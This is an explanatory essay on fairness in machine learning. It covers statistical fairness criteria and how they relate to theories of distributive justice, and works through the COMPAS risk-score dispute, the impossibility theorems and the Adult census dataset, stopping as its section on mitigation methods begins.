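# Fair machine learning research and its limits as an account of justice

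## What a fairness criterion is, and what a theory of justice asks

Fair machine learning research studies discrimination by predictive models and ways to reduce it. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use such models to decide, for example, who gets a loan, who waits in jail for trial or who gets an interview. Most work in the field starts from a fairness criterion, a statistical condition on a model's predictions, usually that some rate be equal across protected groups. A protected group is a group of people who share an attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law restricts discrimination. Researchers check whether a model meets the condition and, if it does not, retrain or adjust it until it does. In the encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias*, Birhane (2026) writes that researchers study problems inside the model most, though problems can also start earlier, when somebody frames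 the task or collects the data, or later, once the model is in use.

Philosophers have argued for much longer about distributive justice, or how a society should share out benefits and burdens. Both literatures bear on whether a model that meets a fairness criterion produces a just result. The answer depends on what the criterion measures, which is easiest to see with numbers.

### From a score to a table of errors

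Imagine a college that offers a hard one-year course and wants to admit people who will finish it. It has records of past students' school grades and work history, and of whether they finished. Whether a student finished is the target variable, the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that link the other entries to the target variable, and the resulting model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning a better chance of finishing. The college picks a threshold, say 0.5, and admits everyone above it. The score and the threshold together make a classifier, a rule that puts each person into one of two classes.

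The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, shows that a threshold of one half gives the fewest errors when the score is the true probability of the outcome. A college should set it higher if admitting a student who drops out is much worse for it than rejecting one who would have done well.

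Deleting the column that records the protected attribute usually fails to make such a model fair, because the other columns carry the same information. The textbook's example is that visits to Pinterest had a slight correlation with being female. One such clue is nearly useless, but a browsing history holds many, and together they can identify a person's sex quite accurately. A model that would have used the attribute can use these clues instead. So researchers generally keep the attribute and use it to compare results across groups.

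Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply to the college, and that the college knows which of them would finish if admitted. No real college could know this about every applicant.

| | Group A, would finish | Group A, would not | Group B, would finish | Group B, would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College admits | 40 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| College rejects | 10 | 40 | 4 | 64 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

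Statisticians call the four cells for each group a confusion matrix. Group A has 40 true positives (applicants the college admits who would finish), 10 false positives (applicants it admits who would not finish), 10 false negatives (applicants it rejects who would have finished) and 40 true negatives. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

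"Positive" is the technical term for the class a model is meant to identify. That class differs between applications, which often confuses people who read about more than one. At the college, a false positive is a student who is admitted and then drops out. In a criminal court, where the model is meant to identify future offenders, a false positive is somebody it wrongly flags as dangerous.

### Four criteria and three families

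Three of the best-known criteria follow directly from the table.

| Criterion | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants whom the college admits | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate: share of would-be finishers whom it admits | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| | False positive rate: share of would-be dropouts whom it admits | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
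| Predictive parity | Share of the people it admits who would finish | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |

The college's classifier satisfies equalized odds but fails the other two criteria. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot in general satisfy all three at once. This conflict is central to the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, is the simplest criterion. Slides for a Stanford probability course by Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021) describe a looser version in American law, the 80% rule, which requires one group's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of the other's. The college would fail that too, since 32 is 64% of 50. The textbook's next chapter, *Relative notions of fairness*, gives the best case for demographic parity. Individuals differ in ability and ambition, but one can hold that these differences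 cancel out across whole groups. A gap between groups would then be a sign that opportunities were unequal earlier.

Demographic parity concerns only how many people the college takes from each group, not which ones. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, describe an institution that picks unqualified members of a group in order to justify discriminating against it later. With the numbers above, the college could select 50 people from group A carefully and 50 from group B at random. The admission rates would match, but 40 of the 50 from group A would finish, against about 10 of the 50 from group B, and the college could then cite that record against group B. A milder version apparently occurs in hiring, where firms that face audits of their interview lists invite enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

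Equalized odds rules out drawing group B's students from a hat while selecting group A's carefully. The draw admits half of group B's finishers and half of its dropouts, while careful selection admits 80% of group A's finishers and 20% of its dropouts. The criterion rests on the idea that people with the same outcome have the same claim on the decision, and that no group should bear more than its share of the mistakes. It therefore defines merit by the target variable. If group B's students used to drop out because the college scheduled its classes during their working hours, then equalizing error rates with respect to "finished" treats the students who dropped out for that reason as less deserving of a place. *Classification* accepts this objection but adds that it applies equally to all supervised learning, and that where nobody can agree on an adequate target variable, the right course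 may be to stop predicting.

Calibration is closely related to predictive parity, but it applies to the score before anyone sets a threshold. A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group. A stricter form also requires that rate to equal the score, so that in both group A and group B, 70% of the people who score 0.7 finish. Calibration is appealing because an admissions officer can interpret the score without knowing the applicant's group.

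However, a calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity once a threshold is applied. Say the college admits 40 people from each group, and all of them score either 0.6 or 0.9. In group A, 10 score 0.6 and 30 score 0.9; in group B, 30 score 0.6 and 10 score 0.9. If the score is calibrated in both groups, 33 of the 40 from group A finish (6 plus 27) and 27 of the 40 from group B finish (18 plus 9), so predictive parity fails.

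A model can also be calibrated for a group while using almost no information about its members. A model that gives all 100 members of group B a score of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated for them, since 20 of them would finish. With a threshold of 0.5, it rejects all 100, including the 20 who would finish. For this reason, *Relative notions of fairness* treats calibration only as a useful sanity check on a model's accuracy.

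Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, but *Classification* sorts them into three families. R stands for the score or decision, Y for the true outcome and G for the group. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar | means "among people with the same".

- Independence (R ⊥ G): the score or decision has no statistical connection with the group. Demographic parity belongs here.
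- Separation (R ⊥ G | Y): among people with the same outcome, it has no connection with the group. This is equalized odds.
- Sufficiency (Y ⊥ G | R): among people with the same score or decision, the outcome has no connection with the group. Calibration belongs here, and so does predictive parity, which is the half of the condition that concerns people with a positive decision.

*The Fairness Field Guide*, a survey, assigns fourteen named metrics to the three families. The idea behind sufficiency is the oldest. In the 1960s T. Anne Cleary, who studied whether the SAT, an American college entrance test, was biased against Black students, proposed that a test is unbiased if knowing a student's group does not improve predictions made from the score. Sufficiency is also the easiest to satisfy. Ordinary training with no fairness constraint tends to roughly achieve it, provided that group membership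 can be inferred from the data, so a regulator who requires calibration may be asking for very little change.

### Individual fairness

All of these are conditions on averages. *The Fairness Field Guide* points out that they guarantee something to the "average" member of a group but nothing to any particular person. Dwork and colleagues instead propose that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly, a principle now called individual fairness.

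To make this exact they assume a metric, a function d that gives the distance between any two applicants x and y with respect to the task at hand, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who are as different as possible. The classifier M gives each applicant a probability of each decision, and for every pair it must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. When the only decisions are to admit or to reject, D can simply be the difference between the two chances of admission. If two applicants lie 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a place, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. A sharp threshold breaks the condition, because applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 get chances of 0% and 100%. The college would need something like a weighted lottery around the line.

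A classifier that gives everybody the same chance meets the condition trivially. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the institution assign a loss to each kind of decision, then look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the condition. This is a linear program, so it can be solved efficiently.

Nearly everything now depends on the metric d, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying access to such a metric is among the hardest parts of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they expect that a regulator or other outside body would typically impose it, or a civil rights organisation propose it. The data alone do not determine it. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on medical prognosis, gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, whose recorded traits differ greatly but who may be similarly prone to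 stroke. Taken alone, the principle requires little more than consistency. *Relative notions of fairness* gives a more troubling example, in which an employer counts applicants as similar when they would accept the same low salary, and then treats them with perfect consistency.

The condition also does not guarantee equality between groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in admission rates it permits equals the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to be moved for the group to match the other. If the college measures the distance between applicants by the difference in their likelihood of finishing, groups A and B are far apart, and the condition allows the college to admit them at very different rates.

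### What the eight numbers leave out

Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity depend only on the eight inner cells of the college's table. (Calibration also needs the scores.) *Classification* calls such criteria observational. They don't take into account how the numbers came about. The cells can be the same whether a gap in admission rates comes from an officer's spite or from bad schools where group B lives.

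The criteria also take no account of people who never applied. Suppose the college's recruiters discourage a random half of group B from applying. The cells for group B fall from 16, 16, 4 and 64 to 8, 8, 2 and 32. The college still admits 32% of the group's applicants, the true and false positive rates are still 80% and 20%, and half of the people it admits still finish. The results on every criterion are the same as before, although fifty people have lost their chance of a place.

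*Relative notions of fairness* uses an example of this kind to argue that statistical criteria alone are not enough to show that a system is fair. It also rejects the view that the criteria have no moral content, and treats them as one component of fairness among others. This seems right, but it is vague without an account of the other components, and philosophers have the better vocabulary for describing them.

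### Measure and rule

A principle of distributive justice has a measure, which is what is distributed, and a rule for how to distribute it. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, takes this distinction from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and observes that fair machine learning often merges the two into a single "fairness metric". Someone who demands equal false positive rates in a criminal court has chosen both, and needs to defend each choice separately. The measure is the chance that a person who would not reoffend is flagged as likely to reoffend, and the rule is equality.

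The first question is which rule to apply to a given measure. Suppose the measure is the false negative rate, the chance that the college turns away somebody who would have finished, which is 20% for both groups in the table. A new model would cut it to 10% in group A and 15% in group B and make nothing else worse. A rule of strict equality favours the old model, while a rule that gives priority to the worst-off favours the new one, because capable applicants from group B do better under it. A sufficiency rule (unrelated to the statistical family of that name) requires that everyone has enough, so the verdict depends on the threshold; if it is "no more than 15%", only the new model passes. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, *capabilitarian justice and meta-theoretical concerns* (2014), lists all three rules and stresses that a commitment to one measure leaves the choice among them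 open.

Whether a rule of equality is met also depends on what is measured. If most of the capable applicants whom the college rejects from group A have offers elsewhere, and those from group B have none, the two groups can have equal rates of wrongful rejection but very unequal losses. In other cases, the same thing benefits some people and harms others. *Relative notions of fairness* mentions targeted advertising, which may tell a wealthy person about something useful and lead a poor one to a payday loan. Equal exposure to the advertisements would still satisfy demographic parity.

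### Equality of what?

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in his 1979 Stanford lecture *Equality of What?* that people who disagree about justice often all favour equality but differ over what should be equal. Even utilitarianism, in which only the sum of everyone's utility matters, contains a kind of equality, because that sum is largest when one more unit of income would benefit everyone equally.

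One of Sen's cases concerns two people, one of whom has a disability and gets half as much utility as the other from any given income. Suppose there are 100 units of income to divide, and utility grows with the square root of income. Equal incomes means 50 each. Total utility is largest when the disabled person gets 20 and the other gets 80, because the other turns income into utility more efficiently. Equal utility requires the reverse, 80 for the disabled person and 20 for the other. These principles differ in whether they measure income or utility, and in whether they equalize it or maximize the total. If the two people were alike, all three principles would lead to 50 each, but Sen's point is that people differ, so the choice of principle affects how much each person gets.

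Three answers have dominated the debate about the measure. On the resources view, which John Rawls defended, the measure is the goods people hold, including rights, liberties, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect as well as income and wealth. On the welfare view, it is people's happiness or satisfied desires, which economists can combine across persons in a social welfare function. On the capability view, which Sen proposed in the lecture, it is people's "real opportunities to do and be what they have reason to value", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011). The choice of measure also goes by other names. Thomas Pogge notes in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* that Sen speaks of the "space" of equality and G. A. Cohen of its "currency".

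Lundgard argues that fair machine learning has often judged justice by the resources people receive, by framing its problem as allocating some good across people. This description fits demographic parity well, since an admission rate reflects only the places a group receives, not what those places do for anyone. It fits calibration less well, because a calibrated score does not itself allocate anything.

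Complaints against a model can be procedural or relational as well as distributive. Procedural complaints concern how the decision was made, including whether a rejected applicant can get an explanation, correct a wrong record or appeal. Relational complaints concern how people stand towards one another, as when a policy marks one group as inferior, whatever it does to anybody's share. These categories overlap, since institutions often change a procedure to change who gets what, but a model can do well on one count and badly on another. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks readers to imagine the COMPAS risk score without any racial disparity. Courts would still be locking people up before trial for what they might do later, with the help of a score that defendants may find hard to understand or challenge. Narayanan takes no side on whether such detention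 is legitimate, and argues only that this debate is separate from the one about disparities.

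## Risk scores in criminal courts: COMPAS and the conflict between criteria

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts in many parts of the United States use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its maker, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, bases the estimate on the defendant's record and a questionnaire about subjects such as work, housing, drug use and crime among friends and family. Race is not an input. Much of the formula is secret. Some researchers have written that it uses 137 inputs, but equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of those items play no part in the risk score.

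In May 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS scores were biased against Black defendants, which Northpointe denied. Both sides had correct figures from the same data, and efforts to explain how that was possible shaped much of the current research on fairness criteria.

### What ProPublica counted

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes ProPublica's method. Reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in about 4% of a sample they checked. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but not traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing. They calculated the error rates from the 7,214 people for whom they had two full years of records.

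Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, because Northpointe's guide for practitioners says both attract more interest from supervision agencies.

| | Black, no new arrest | Black, new arrest | White, no new arrest | White, new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 990 | 532 | 1,139 | 461 |
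| Medium or high score | 805 | 1,369 | 349 | 505 |
| Total | 1,795 | 1,901 | 1,488 | 966 |

A false positive here is somebody with a medium or high score who had no new arrest. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). False negatives, meaning low scores for people who did have a new arrest, were more common for white defendants (48%) than for Black defendants (28%). When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of crime, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to have a false positive. Some critics thought it too strict to count medium scores as well.

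Northpointe's reply used the rows of this table instead of the columns. Among people with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so such a score had about the same predictive value in both groups. On this basis, equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the finding of racial bias. The scores were also roughly calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

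A judge knows the score and has to predict the outcome, and so has reason to care about the rows. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the columns.

### Why both kinds of equality cannot hold

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the gap in error rates follows from equal predictive value and unequal base rates. In the Broward County data, the base rate of recidivism is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

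Write p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate (the share of reoffenders whom the score flags) and PPV for the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who reoffend). In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags TPR × pN of them. These correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

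FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40% in the first group and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 17% in the second. With 100 people in each group, the score wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who would not reoffend in the first and 12 of the 70 in the second.

Lowering the 40% false positive rate to 17% while keeping PPV at 0.6 would, under the formula, require TPR in that group to fall to about 26%. The score would then miss 74% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 40% in the other group, so the inequality would move from false positives to false negatives.

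Most of COMPAS's gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in base rates, although its PPV and TPR also differed between the two groups. With the same PPV and TPR as Black defendants (0.63 and 0.72) but their own base rate, white defendants would have had a false positive rate of 27%. The gap would then have been 17 percentage points instead of 21. Chouldechova also found large gaps in both error rates across the possible cutoffs, so defining "high risk" differently would not have removed them.

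Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in the stricter sense: within each group, it equals the frequency of the outcome.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
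- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that all three criteria can hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Suppose that in both groups the average score is y for reoffenders and x for everyone else. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = py + (1 − p)x, or p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. If x is above zero, only one value of p solves this equation, so both groups must have that base rate. If x is zero, y must be 1, so the score predicts perfectly.

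The exceptions don't offer much practical help. Nobody can predict crime perfectly, and equal base rates guarantee only that some score meets the conditions, possibly one that gives everybody the same number. Requiring the conditions to hold only approximately doesn't avoid the conflict either, because Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all three can nearly hold only when one of the exceptions nearly holds. The argument applies equally to a judge's private estimates and to scores produced by a computer.

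Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a related reason. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, who work at the Dutch justice ministry, show in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) that the two are compatible only if base rates are equal or the classifier is random. In their hypothetical bank, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay a mortgage on time. The bank could satisfy both criteria by shortlisting, in each group, 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, but a lottery would do the same. They want regulators to check base rates before relying on demographic parity, which is popular in law partly because applying it doesn't require knowing the true outcomes. Demographic parity has few defenders in criminal courts, and Chouldechova sets it aside as hard to motivate in that setting.

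### One threshold for everyone

If the criteria conflict, a court needs some reason for choosing between them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues start from the court's goals. They assume that it wants to prevent violent crime but counts each detention as a harm equal to c violent crimes. When c is 0.3, detaining ten people is worthwhile if it prevents more than three violent crimes. Detaining a person whose risk is r produces an average gain of r − c, so the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is above c, regardless of race, and release everyone else.

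If the court must also equalize detention rates or false positive rates, the best rule generally has a separate threshold for each race. The court might, for instance, detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think this conflicts with another important idea of equality, that everybody should face the same standard.

To measure what would be lost by imposing the constraints, they built their own risk model without race and applied it to 3,377 Broward County defendants, counting only new arrests for violent crime as reoffending. They compared each constrained rule with a single risk threshold for all defendants, and required every rule to detain 30% of them.

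| What must be equal across races | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rate | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rate among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also produced large disparities. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, the shares were 32% and 14%.

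Corbett-Davies and Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that differences in error rates between groups are poor evidence of discrimination. An error rate averages over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it, so two groups with different spreads of risk will usually have different error rates even if the court holds them to the same standard. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Forcing the rates to match can mean jailing low-risk members of one group and releasing high-risk members of the other.

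Treating people of similar risk similarly can also require a court to use a protected attribute. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin has adopted separate tools for this reason. In ProPublica's data, 48% of women with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 61% of men with a high score. Northpointe offered a version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

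Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating risk as accurately as possible and then applying one threshold to everyone. They do not rely on calibration, because a calibrated score can leave out most of the relevant information. A bank that scored applicants by neighbourhood alone, for example, could have calibrated scores and still turn down creditworthy minority applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that their approach can fail where a decision has wide effects on other people, as in lending or education, where different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth or increase the benefits of a diverse student body.

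The estimated losses from fairness constraints are calculated from arrest records, which measure crime imperfectly. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) base their objection on this in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. They argue that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, only on whom the police arrest. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, predictions that match arrest records less closely because of a fairness constraint could still match actual offending just as well, or even better.

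Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate the effect of race on COMPAS scores by weighting or matching people so that the groups have similar recorded characteristics. Depending on the method, they find scores 12% to 19% higher for Black defendants. This is better evidence than a raw comparison of averages, but these methods can only remove recorded differences, and COMPAS uses questionnaire answers that other researchers may not have. They also conclude that models such as COMPAS worsen the bias in their training data. However, they treat ProPublica's file as the training data, although ProPublica assembled it from scores COMPAS had already produced, so this conclusion applies better to models trained on the file than to COMPAS itself.

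Their objection about arrests is not enough to dismiss the 7% and 9% in the table, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only arrests for violence, which researchers believe are less distorted than arrests for minor offences such as drug use. The disagreement therefore depends on how closely arrests for violence track actual violence in each group, and researchers cannot determine that from court records.

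### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further than the defenders of a single threshold. He argues that none of eleven criteria in the literature, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for a predictive algorithm to be fair. He therefore rejects the argument, made by others, that the impossibility theorems make some unfairness inevitable.

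Hedden imagines people who are each given a random coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. Every coin has a label with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that number as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above one half. The algorithm ignores the room, uses the only relevant information, and predicts as well as any method could, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Suppose the coins fall as follows, with results that match their chances exactly.

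| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 | 6/10 |

Although the base rates are equal, the algorithm satisfies only calibration. It violates equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity (it predicts heads for 12 people in room A and 10 in room B). The cases are clear in room A and marginal in room B, so the algorithm makes more mistakes in room B without treating anybody there differently.

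The argument is logically valid, since one fair algorithm that violates a criterion shows that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. But Hedden says that room membership is unlike race, which has a history of oppression and influences both how people behave and what their records contain. He also allows that unequal error rates can be some evidence of unfairness, and that a fair algorithm can exist in an unfair society or be used to make unfair decisions.

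Most published replies concern how the rooms differ from real groups. One, in a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system. But it argues that Hedden's reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use, and that some criteria may be necessary for some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several other replies. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and somebody could improve it without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. They think the difference in accuracy matters because of background injustice, which the coin example lacks. Grant points out that a poor person who would not reoffend often has no way to show it, because living in a poor neighbourhood counts as evidence against them.

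Lily Hu criticises calibration, the one criterion that Hedden keeps. Hedden favours it because it gives a score the same meaning whatever group a person belongs to. Hu replies that an imperfect score can be calibrated for one pair of groups but never for every possible grouping. COMPAS scores, for example, mean roughly the same for Black and white defendants but not for men and women.

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, instead tries to keep both criteria by comparing only people who are alike in every respect except the protected attribute. Matched groups should have much the same base rates, which removes the conflict shown by the theorems. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race and sex partly consist of the traits that would have to be matched. If society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, comparing only mathematics graduates leaves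 out part of what being a man or a woman involves.

### Error rates as evidence, and what follows from an error

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends comparisons of error rates on more modest grounds. Any threshold reflects a judgement about how much worse it is to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, and a court should make the same judgement for Black and white defendants. She therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In ProPublica's table, COMPAS made 805 false positives and 532 false negatives for Black defendants, a ratio of about three to two. For white defendants it made 349 and 461, or about three to four. This difference suggests that wrongly flagging Black defendants was treated as less serious.

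The ratio of false positives to false negatives can differ between groups even when a court weighs the two errors identically in each. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a sign of unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. Suppose everyone's risk of reoffending is either 60% or 30%, and a court flags everyone above 50%. In a group with 60 people at the higher risk and 40 at the lower, there will be 24 false positives and 12 false negatives, a ratio of two to one. In a group with 20 people at the higher risk and 80 at the lower, there will be 8 false positives and 24 false negatives, a ratio of one to three. An unequal ratio is therefore a good reason to investigate a score, but it may have an innocent explanation.

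Other critics doubt that the choice between criteria deserves so much attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Green and Hu's complaint that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Ben Green has argued that the conflict looks inescapable only when analysis considers nothing beyond the decision. Researchers can also ask why the groups have different base rates and what happens to people after the decision.

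Chouldechova's work shows how much the second of these questions matters. She considers a policy that gives people with high scores a heavier penalty than people with low scores. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a medium or high COMPAS score meant 100 extra days in jail, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 45 extra days there and white ones 23. If it meant 10 extra days, the impossibility theorems would still hold, but the averages would fall to 4.5 and 2.3 days, a tenth of the harm.

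The theorems still hold, and a court that must rank defendants now cannot wait for base rates to converge. Green's point is stronger as advice to legislators, who can change a score's consequences, than to judges who receive it.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model both questions formally. In their model, people know that an imperfect classifier will judge them, and each decides whether to comply with some rule. Compliance has a personal cost, but it raises the chance of a favourable decision from FPR to TPR ("positive" now means favourable). A person complies when the cost is at most r × (TPR − FPR), where r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes, is how much a favourable decision is worth to them. An institution can now influence base rates. It can randomize some decisions until error rates match across groups, then adjust the stakes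 until equal shares of each group comply. Equalized odds and predictive parity then both hold.

Reconciling the two criteria may require unequal stakes. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the costs of compliance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other. Suppose compliance raises the chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points. If the stakes are 2 for everyone, 84% of the first group and 50% of the second comply. Raising the second group's compliance rate to 84% requires stakes of 4 for that group. In a court, this could mean attaching twice the penalty to the same classification because of the defendant's group. Penn and Patty prove that equal stakes cannot reconcile the two criteria when one group faces higher costs throughout, in the sense of this example.

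They say that the model suits continuing choices such as paying tax, but not fixed facts such as a criminal history. Future offending might in principle respond to incentives, but defendants would have to understand what the score rewards. With COMPAS, they would be guessing at a secret formula that draws partly on their past.

### Detention on a prediction

ProPublica's table records scores and arrests but not judges' decisions, and judges can ignore the scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Albright of judges who received bail recommendations based on risk scores. The judges were more likely to override the recommendation for Black defendants by imposing cash bail when it had not called for any. Risk scores can therefore meet a fairness criterion even if decisions about detention do not.

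Even a criterion that applied to the detentions themselves would count them all equally, as does the argument for a single threshold, in which c is the same for everybody. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that c could vary from person to person without much change to their mathematics, but that it is hard to estimate for each individual in practice. The change could matter a great deal to the defendants. If two people each have a 35% risk of violent crime and a court sets c at 0.3, the court detains both. But if one of them would lose a job and a home in jail, and c is therefore 0.5 for that person, the court should release that person under the same formula. Robert Long argues on similar grounds that fairness requires different thresholds for two groups when a mistake harms one more than the other. The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch adds two demands to the procedural ones, that the burden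 on each individual be proportionate and that the procedure be compatible with a just distribution across society as a whole. Testing whether a procedure meets either demand would take information about what happened to people in jail and afterwards, which a table of scores and arrests doesn't contain.

None of this settles whether a court should detain anyone because of a prediction, which Narayanan treats as a separate question from disparities. About 60% of the people in Broward County who scored 7 had a new arrest, including arrests for non-violent offences. If a judge had jailed 100 of them before trial, about 40 would have been detained over crimes they were not going to commit, as far as arrests can show, and the other 60 over crimes they had not yet committed. Calibration means that these numbers are about the same for Black and white defendants, but it gives no reason to think that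 60%, or any other percentage, is high enough to justify detention.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention that a county could supervise people outside jail or offer them services that make reoffending less likely. If a high score led to such help, the higher false positive rate among Black defendants would mean that more of them received help they did not need.

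## The Adult census dataset: fairness as an optimisation problem

ProPublica assembled its COMPAS file to investigate a tool that courts were using, but researchers who develop methods for making models fairer more often start with suitable data that are already public. One of their favourites is Adult, a dataset that Barry Becker extracted from the US Census Bureau's records for 1994. People usually call it census data, although it comes from a household survey. It covers 48,842 people and lists details including each person's age, education, occupation, marital status, working hours, race and sex. The task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

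No institution needs this prediction, since the survey already recorded people's incomes. Researchers use Adult because it is free and tidy, a laptop can train a model on it in seconds, and it contains a large income gap between protected groups. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than $50,000. Researchers generally use "above $50,000" as the positive class, and some treat it as a stand-in for a favourable decision such as a loan.

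### Setting up the problem

A typical paper takes one of the fairness criteria, chooses a protected attribute, and looks for the most accurate classifier that roughly satisfies the criterion. Write h(x) for the prediction about a person with characteristics x, y for the true answer, and ℓ for the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With n people in the data, the problem is to

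minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) subject to gap(h) ≤ ε.

The first part is the average loss. The gap is the between-group difference that the criterion forbids, and ε (epsilon) is the largest gap the researcher will accept. For demographic parity between men and women, the gap is the difference between the shares of men and women whom the classifier labels as high earners.

A classifier that makes no mistakes labels men as high earners at a rate about 19 percentage points higher than women, because that is the gap in the data. If ε is 0.05, the gap has to shrink to 5 points. Women are only a third of the dataset, so accuracy falls least if the classifier wrongly labels another 2,340 women as high earners, which lowers it from 100% to 95.2%. If ε is zero, the classifier has to mislabel 3,150 women, and accuracy falls to 93.6%. Nobody's income changes in either case. Equalized odds would not reduce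 this classifier's accuracy, because it has no errors to equalize.

Classifiers trained on Adult label roughly 85% of people correctly. Researchers train one on part of the data, test it on the rest, repeat this for several values of ε, and plot accuracy against the gap. A new method counts as an improvement if it is more accurate than older ones at the same gap. Accuracy can mislead here, because a classifier that labels nobody a high earner is right 76% of the time and has no gap on either criterion.

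### Changing the data, the training or the thresholds

Researchers classify methods for solving the problem as pre-processing, in-processing or post-processing, depending on whether they intervene before, during or after training.

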